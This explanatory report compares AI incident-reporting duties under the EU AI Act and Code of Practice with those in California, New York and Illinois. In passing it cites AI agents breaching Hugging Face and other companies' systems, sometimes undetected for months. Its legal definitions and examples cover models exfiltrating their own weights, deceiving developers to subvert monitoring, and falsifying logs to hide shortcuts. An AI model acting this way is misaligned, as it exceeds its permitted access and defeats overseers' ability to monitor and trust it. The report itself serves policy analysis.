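# Reporting one frontier AI incident to many governments, and proposals to report it once

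## Why one AI incident can be owed to several governments

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, drug makers, banks and nuclear plants have long had to report incidents, and legislators began to extend similar duties to AI in the 2020s. The newest of these laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them. California's threshold, for example, is 10^26 arithmetic operations. These laws require the company that trains such a model, called a frontier developer, to report incidents.

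Developers train most frontier models in the United States and China, but people use them almost everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) points out that training determines what a model can do and that every product built on the model inherits those abilities. A flaw can therefore surface in many countries at once. For example, a developer in San Francisco might sell access to its model to a software firm in Dublin, whose scheduling tool runs in a hospital in São Paulo. If the model fails and patients are harmed, the victims are in Brazil, the firm that sold the tool is in the European Union, and the only people who can inspect or change the model are in California. All three governments have a reasonable claim to hear about it.

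Few governments have turned that claim into law. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that ten imposed no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Of the rest, only the European Union had a binding duty in force for companies that provide models. In the others, the duty applied to different parties, such as financial companies in South Korea, or appeared only in guidance or an unpassed bill. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that China has required AI services to report illegal content to the government since 2023. In the United States, California has a reporting law in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

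Older laws can require additional reports. An AI failure that exposes personal data may also be a data breach, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to report to a data protection authority within 72 hours. Some countries also use older reporting systems for AI incidents themselves. India routes some of them through its cyber-incident system, and South Korea's only reporting provision runs through its existing system for financial incidents. Schwab and colleagues see a weakness in this approach, because an AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may trigger no duty to report, however severe it is. The number of offices a company must notify therefore depends on the type of harm as well as on where the incident happened.

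### The parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a reporting duty unless it specifies an addressee, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Most of the 27 existing provisions they found fail this test, as 19 have no stated consequence and only six have a deadline in hours or days. The test is a little strict about deadlines. Under a duty to report "without undue delay", a regulator could still penalise a company that waited six months, though the two would argue about when the delay became undue.

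Comparing duties across borders takes a finer division. A reporting law has to settle:

- who must report
- the reporting threshold, meaning the kind and degree of harm or danger an event must reach before a report is compulsory
- the clock start, meaning the moment from which the deadline counts
- the deadline
- the recipient
- the contents of the report
- any follow-up reports, since the first one often goes in before anyone knows the cause
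- confidentiality, meaning who else may read the report
- the penalty for not reporting

The threshold depends on how a law defines an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that some definitions cover only harm that has happened, while others include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They also raise the problem of whether to count a fault that recurs across thousands of users as one incident or thousands. The choice can determine whether anyone has to report it. For example, forty small losses may each stay below a threshold that their total would cross.

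When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which a model under test took an unintended action in July, its developer detected this in late September, and the affected organisation heard of it in early October. A 15-day deadline that started at the event would have expired before the developer knew there was anything to report. If the deadline had started at detection, the October notice would probably have been on time.

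A traffic accident in California shows how two reporting duties can differ in all of these parts. Suppose two cars collide on a city street, one driver hurts her neck, and repairs to her car cost $3,000. Each driver must file one report with the police under section 20008 of the California Vehicle Code and another with the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) under section 16000. Section 20012 governs who may read the police report, and section 16005 governs who may read the DMV report.

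| Part of the duty | Report to the police | Report to the DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The driver | The driver, or an insurance agent, broker or legal representative on the driver's behalf |
| Threshold | Injury or death | Injury, death, or more than $1,000 of damage to one person's property |
| Clock start | The accident | The accident; for an employer's vehicle, the moment the driver tells the employer |
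| Deadline | 24 hours | 10 days |
| Recipient | City police or the California Highway Patrol | The DMV in Sacramento |
| Contents | A written report; the file may include diagrams and witness statements | Names and addresses of people complaining of injury, and evidence of insurance |
| Follow-up | City police send a copy to the Highway Patrol the next month | After a suspension, an uninsured driver must keep proof of insurance on file for three years |
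| Confidentiality | Anyone with a proper interest may have the whole report | The DMV releases a short list of facts, such as names, vehicles, time and place, and insurers |
| Penalty | None in section 20008 itself | Suspension of the driving licence |

Small changes to the facts affect who hears about the accident and when. If nobody is hurt, only the DMV is owed a report. If one driver was in a company van, that driver has five days to tell the employer, who then has ten days to file with the DMV, so the employer's report can arrive as late as fifteen days after the collision.

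In California, a driver's accident reports to the DMV and to the police do not replace each other. The DMV's page for its form, *Report of Traffic Accident Occurring in California (SR-1)*, tells drivers to file it in addition to any report they make to the police or their insurer. The Walnut Creek Police Department's *Report a Car Accident* tells local drivers the same. The DMV collects its form to check that drivers can pay for the damage they cause, and the officer at a suspension hearing is not allowed to consider how the accident happened or whose fault it was. Those questions are central for the police, so a report written for one office would leave out much of what the other needs.

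### What governments want reports for

Governments want AI incident reports for emergency response, for enforcement and for learning, and each purpose favours a different kind of report.

An authority that may have to contain an incident needs to hear about it quickly, even if the report is incomplete. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, lists events that should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. They include AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the developer's control, and the developer's loss of control over a model. The proposal's reasons are that there is little time to intervene and that no single organisation can see the whole path from the failure to the harm. Reports made this early will often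 get details wrong, and some will be false alarms.

For enforcement, accurately establishing who was responsible matters more than doing it quickly. Investigators want to know what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short. People trying to prevent a repeat need the same details, but about many more events, including near misses, and they need a way to share the lessons with other developers.

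A company has less reason to be candid when its report may be used against it. Hoefer notes that a frank account of a failure is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare because the two aims tend to require conflicting designs. A voluntary scheme run by a regulator would fail, for instance, if people expected to be fined for what they reported. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

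*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the think tank GovAI, recommends pursuing both aims together. It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and for trials of safe harbours, which limit the legal risk to companies that report early and candidly. It is not yet known whether this approach would work for AI. The tension between the two aims affects any plan to merge reports, because a company that knows its report will go to every authority at once may write it with the strictest one in mind.

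The reporting forms also differ. Sidhu and colleagues compared several and attribute the variation to a lack of consensus on what incident reports are for. The European Commission's draft template focuses on identifying the product, with fields for serial numbers and software versions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed much fuller technical documentation. The framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts more weight on how people were using the system and how autonomously it acted.

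### Repeated filing and contradictory records

Overlapping duties make companies report the same event repeatedly, often while the same staff are still dealing with it. In 2023, for example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted 45 federal requirements in effect for reporting cyber incidents, according to the law firm Wiley in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. A later count by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, found at least 125 reporting obligations in 80 cybersecurity regulations, though these cover security plans and audits as well as incidents, according to Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*. Frontier developers face far fewer duties under AI-specific laws, which so far involve only a handful of authorities. The argument that reporting is too burdensome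 is therefore weaker for them, although each new law strengthens it.

Governments can also end up with contradictory records of the same incident, and reducing the number of filings does not necessarily prevent this. A developer that reports to one government after two days and to another after two weeks will probably give different figures for the number of people affected, because it has learned more in between. Unless it corrects the earlier report, the two governments will have different accounts. Vague fields cause further discrepancies. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the "end date" of an incident could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Where thresholds differ, one government may have a report and another none. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company notified EU authorities, while Californian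 officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for a compulsory report.

Multiple reports have some value. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, where one central system supplied most of the reports and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff accounted for 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. These reports came from separate observers and went into one database. But a developer that sends its own account to four governments adds no new observer, and the governments may never compare what they received.

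### Four ways to report once

In a report-once arrangement, a single submission satisfies the duties owed to several authorities. There are four main designs, though one of them, the common form, only partly fits this definition.

- Recognition means that one authority accepts a report made under another's law as meeting its own. It is mutual when both authorities do this and one-way when only one does. The thresholds stay different, so an event that falls below the first law's threshold produces no report for the second authority to accept.
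- A single submission hub is one portal that takes a report and passes it to every authority entitled to it. California's accident rules contain a rudimentary version, since a police agency that receives a report about an accident outside its responsibility must forward it to the right one. A hub on its own leaves each law's threshold, deadline and required contents as they were.
- A common form is an agreed set of fields and definitions for authorities that still receive separate reports. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published one for banks and other financial firms, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). The Bank for International Settlements, in a 2026 summary of FIRE, lists simpler compliance for firms and more comparable data for authorities among its aims. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework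 for AI incidents* (2025) applies the idea to AI. A common form leaves thresholds and deadlines alone, and FIRE expressly excludes both.
- A lead authority handles an event on behalf of the others concerned, or together with them. Governments outside the arrangement keep their own thresholds, deadlines and forms, and a developer must still report to them separately.

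## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models and has been in force since 2 August 2025. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and will have little practical effect before December 2027. A high-risk system may run on a frontier developer's model, so one failure can lead to reports under both articles.

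The duty on model providers is a single clause, Article 55(1)(c), which is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. A provider must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The clause does not set a deadline in days, list the report's contents, or specify when a national authority should also receive it.

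Article 55 covers only models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the AI Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model do not automatically take on a provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, so the duty to report usually stays with the original developer.

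### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, that directly or indirectly causes at least one of these outcomes:

- A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health. One victim is enough.
- Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption to its management or operation. The Act does not define "irreversible". A power cut that engineers repair in six hours may be serious without meeting this test.
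- The incident infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. There is no minimum severity. Hiring software that marks down applicants because of their sex could qualify even if it affected one person.
- Property or the environment suffers serious harm. The Act gives no monetary figure.

The words "directly or indirectly" extend the definition to harm that occurs through a human decision, as when a nurse gives the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. But the definition only covers harm that happens, so it excludes near misses. For example, it would not apply if a developer noticed someone using its model to plan an attack on a water plant and cut off access in time.

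Fundamental-rights incidents are harder to recognise than deaths, because the developer must make a legal judgement to know whether there is anything to report. Reporting one also comes close to conceding that somebody broke the law. A recital in the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not stop an authority from using the facts in a report as evidence.

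Article 55 does not limit the duty to incidents inside the EU. On its face, it could require a developer that sells a model in Europe to report a death in Brazil to the EU. It is less clear whether the duty covers models still in development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, while the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development. An accident during internal testing of an unreleased model may therefore fall under the Code's wording but not the Act's.

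### Deadlines and contents under the Code of Practice

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. A developer that has signed the Code must send an initial report within:

- 2 days, if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
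- 5 days, if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the removal of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself
- 10 days, if it led to a death
- 15 days, if it led to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to an infringement of fundamental-rights law

The Code permits later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

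In all four cases, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, not when the incident happens or when the developer first hears of it. The developer must report even without proof that the model was the cause, if it suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

A developer may learn that its model was involved in an incident before it has reason to suspect that the model was the cause. Suppose it learns on 1 March that a system running on its model was in use when someone died, but its engineers find no reason to suspect the model until 14 March. If the Code is read literally, the ten-day deadline passed on 11 March, before the developer had anything to report. The developer could argue that "involvement" means causal involvement, which would move the deadline to 24 March, but the Code does not settle which reading is correct.

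The reporting deadline depends on when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so developers could benefit from not looking. The Code therefore requires signatories to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers, users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities.

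An initial report must contain seven items, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. a description of the material that shows how the model was involved
6. what the developer has done or intends to do in response
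7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

If the developer does not yet know something on the list, it must record the gap in the report. A root cause analysis can wait until the later reports, as can any related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It then has 60 days to send a final report covering all nine items. For example, a developer that learns on 1 June that its model played a part in a cybersecurity breach has until 6 June to send the initial report. If it uses the full period each time, it sends updates on 4 July and 1 August. If it resolves the incident on 10 August, the final report is due by 9 October, more than four months after it learned of its model's role.

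The developer has some control over that last date. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce any related systemic risks. A slow response therefore postpones the full analysis of the cause, although the four-weekly updates continue. If a model causes several similar incidents within the reporting period, the developer may cover them all in one report, provided the report is submitted by the deadline for the earliest incident.

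The five-day deadline raises a legal problem because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the outcomes listed in Article 3(49). A breach that exposes personal data may infringe fundamental-rights law, and one that destroys equipment may seriously harm property. But only the Code covers an attack that does neither, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding, and that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach.

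### The legal weight of the Code and the guidelines

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the European Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

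A code of practice assessed as adequate carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms in a recital that codes of practice grant no such presumption. It also removed the Commission's power to approve these codes through a binding implementing act.

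A developer that reports a breach on the fifth day after it happens has good evidence that it avoided undue delay, though the Commission could in principle disagree. If the developer reports on the seventh day, it has missed the Code's deadline but has not automatically broken the Act, because the Commission would still have to show that the delay was undue.

According to METR, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter and Meta has not. A developer that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Such a developer has no fixed deadline for reporting, which gives it more freedom but also more uncertainty. The Commission could well use the Code's deadlines to judge whether it reported too slowly. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

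Commission guidance also helps developers interpret the Act, though only the courts can give a binding interpretation. Article 73 required guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft on 26 September, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The draft discusses the definition of a serious incident but expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Latham & Watkins also list the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. Frontier developers therefore have precise deadlines from the Code but much less help in deciding whether an event is serious enough to report.

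### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 in the first year it applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

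Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so a national authority that receives a copy of a developer's report cannot fine the developer for sending it late. Enforcement also came in stages, and developers had another year, until August 2027, for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

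### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act classifies a system as high-risk either because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I). The definition of a serious incident is the same as for models, and several of the deadlines match. But the reports come from different companies and go to different bodies, and the deadlines start running at different moments.

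| Part of the duty | Models: Article 55 and the Code | High-risk systems: Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The provider of the model | The provider of the system |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | The market surveillance authority in each member state where the incident occurred |
| Clock start for the latest permitted date | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident |
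| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | A complete report if the initial one was incomplete |

A market surveillance authority is a national body that enforces product rules. A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The reporting periods under Article 73 are maximums. Under the main rule on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough.

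Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 73 is best read as requiring reports only from the 2027 and 2028 dates.

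Even then, the reporting duty will not cover many existing systems. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after those dates, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the model inside a product with a more capable one may count as a significant change, but the amendments do not address that case. Article 73 does not apply to cars and aircraft because they have their own safety laws, and the 2026 amendments excluded machinery in the same way. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

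### The overlap rule

Article 73 avoids some duplicate reports. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, paragraph 9 limits its AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental-rights law. Paragraph 10 sets the same limit for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, and those reports go to a national authority that each member state chooses.

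Paragraphs 9 and 10 are close to one-way recognition, but go further in that the AI authority does not receive the other report at all. They remove a filing altogether, unlike the single portal for incident reports that the EU is also planning.

The rule has three limits. Paragraph 9 does not explain what makes two duties equivalent, so a bank that already reports IT failures to its financial supervisor cannot be sure whether a faulty credit-scoring system qualifies. Neither paragraph covers lifts and toys, because they are Annex I products but not medical devices. Article 55 also still applies. If a diagnostic device running on a frontier model contributes to a patient's death, the model's developer must still report the death to the AI Office. The device's manufacturer reports it under medical-device law and owes no AI Act report unless the incident also infringed fundamental rights, so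 the authority responsible for high-risk AI may have no record of the death.

### How one failure reaches both the AI Office and national authorities

Suppose a software company in Lyon sells fire brigades a system that ranks emergency calls, a use listed in Annex III. The system runs on a model from a developer in California. In March 2028, the system ranks a call from Antwerp too low, and a resident dies.

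The fire brigade realises on 3 March that the ranking was wrong. If the deadline runs from the day the brigade became aware, the software company must report to the Belgian market surveillance authority by 13 March, and sooner if it suspects that its system was the cause. The developer hears of its model's involvement on 10 March and, as a signatory of the Code, has until 20 March to report to the AI Office. It may also have to report to the Belgian authority, since the Code requires this "as applicable".

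The Belgian authority must notify the Commission immediately of the report it receives. The Commission will then have two reports of the same death, one from a company that knows how the brigade used the system and one from a company that can examine the model. But neither article requires the companies to agree on the facts or use a common reference number, so officials have to notice that the reports concern the same event.

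A quick repair could also destroy evidence. Under Article 73(6), the software company must inform the authorities before making any change to its system during its investigation that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule does not bind the developer, which might update the model within days as part of its own corrective measures.

If the California developer had built the call-ranking system itself, it would send its report about the system to the AI Office as well, though its two reporting duties would still have different deadlines. Under Article 75, as amended in 2026, the AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, with exceptions that include regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative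 is based, which would be Ireland if the developer's representative were in Dublin. The provision does not require the AI Office to inform the authority in Belgium, where the resident died.

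## California, New York and Illinois: similar laws with different deadlines

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a reportable incident in almost identical words, and the definition is much narrower than the EU's. The laws differ mainly in how soon a developer must report and to whom.

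### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
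- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

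This definition leaves out many serious events. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it to any of the three states, even though the thieves could keep running the model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a report of the same theft within five days. A patient's death after a chatbot recommended the wrong dose could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would probably not qualify in the three states, because a model that gives bad advice has not escaped anyone's control. The laws do not define "loss of control", so a regulator could try a broader reading.

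The laws also leave unclear how much harm must result from a catastrophic risk materialising before a developer has to report it. Suppose a model attacks a payment network without human supervision and causes $300 million of damage before engineers stop it. The natural reading is that the catastrophe itself must happen, so the developer would have nothing to report. But the laws refer only to "harm", so a regulator could argue that $300 million is enough if the attack might have caused $2 billion of damage.

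Deception of the developer is the only category that does not require harm, so it is the only one that covers near misses. It does not cover a model that breaks into another company's servers without deceiving its own developer. Nor does it cover a model that falsifies its logs to hide a shortcut in a coding task, unless this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer judges whether it does, and people outside the company usually lack the information to check. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills could still qualify.

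SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident than its reporting rules do. Under the wider definition, tampering with or stealing model weights also counts if it leads to property damage. This helps determine which employees the rules protect, but it does not widen the duty to report incidents.

### The three reporting duties compared

The table compares SB 53, the RAISE Act as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

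| Part of the duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | The same as California |
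| Clock start | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | The same |
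| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Contents | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | The same | The same |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report |
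| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public-records law | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but under these laws only large ones can be fined for failing to. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Even for large developers, the fines are low. California's maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above that threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers, compared with up to 3% in the EU.

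None of the laws limits the reporting duty to incidents inside the state. New York requires a connection between the state and the model, but a model that New Yorkers can use will almost certainly have one. A developer could therefore have to report an accident in Texas or Brazil to one office in California, one in New York and two in Illinois.

Each report can be much shorter than one under the EU's Code, and a single paragraph could meet the legal minimum. The states don't require a follow-up report, so they may never learn the cause of an incident. New York's law could partly address this, because it authorises the new office to consider requiring more information after an incident. New York and Illinois, but not California, also require large developers to file a statement of ownership that names a contact person for officials.

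The 24-hour rule gives limited early warning because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. All of these except deception of the developer involve harm that has already happened, so for most incidents the rule concerns the danger of further harm. The urgent notice may also go to a different body from the ordinary report, such as Chicago's police if a model's actions put people in the city at risk. The Illinois law does not state that this notice replaces the ordinary report, so the safe course is also to report to both state offices within 72 hours.

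### How different clock starts can produce different records

A developer can be required to report an event to New York and Illinois but not to California. Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 February 2027, engineers find log entries that make it reasonable to believe their model has deceived its monitoring system in a dangerous way. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday 4 February. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", which suggests that an incident must actually have occurred.

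If the engineers find on 8 February that a software fault had corrupted the logs and the model had not deceived anyone, the developer does not have to report anything to California. New York and Illinois would already have reports of an incident that never happened. The developer would have good reason to correct them, but the laws do not require it to file an amended report. An honest mistake in the first report would not normally break the laws' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the ban excludes reasonable statements made in good faith.

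New York's deadline is slightly unclear because the 72 hours can run from either a determination or a reasonable belief, and the law does not specify which prevails. A company will normally have a reasonable belief before it reaches a determination, so a cautious developer would count from the belief.

The states could compare their records, but none of the laws requires an office to tell another state about an incident or to check whether their accounts agree. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own. Illinois has a similar list. New York's office may, at its discretion, share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include another state and perhaps a foreign regulator.

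SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence contract forbade the developer to disclose an incident, California might receive no report. The New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent exception for contracts, although all three laws exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Why New York copied California, and why differences survived

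New York's legislature passed its version of the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass a second bill with the agreed changes.

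That second bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026). It replaced much of the original text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, for example, that the definition of a large developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power. The law firm expects the closer match to make it somewhat easier to comply in several states.

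New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a report due only once an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In negotiations, legislative leaders kept the 72-hour deadline and secured the reasonable-belief test.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a 72-hour reporting period, the same as New York's (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

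Because of these successive bills and amendments, some summaries in circulation are misleading. The *2025 end of session report*, a summary of New York legislation, gives 19 March 2026 as the RAISE Act's start date and the state's Attorney General as the recipient of reports. The March 2026 amendment changed both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) places 1 January 2028 before a list of duties that includes incident reporting. In the enacted text, that date applies only to developers' published safety frameworks and to the audits, and the reporting duty begins a year earlier. Capitol News Illinois gives the property-damage threshold as $1 million, but it is $1 billion.

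### California's first year

SB 53 required California's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for both developers and members of the public to report incidents. Under section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. If it doesn't review public reports, it could miss incidents that a developer has overlooked or kept quiet.

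California's law did not require any figures on incidents during 2026. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary for the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's summaries begin a year later, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. A low count in California would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that frontier models caused little danger in 2026 or that they caused many problems just below the reporting threshold.

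Events in 2026 made the second possibility hard to dismiss. California officials judged that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the threshold, and other cases of AI agents breaking into companies' systems came to light. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which mentions agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. Among other proposals, the agency had to consider expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported.

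Neither the order nor the recommendations that followed changed the definition. The recommendations, announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for expanded incident reporting, compulsory safety standards and independent testing, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California's threshold will still be the original one when the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January.

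SB 53 provides for an annual review, beginning by 1 January 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

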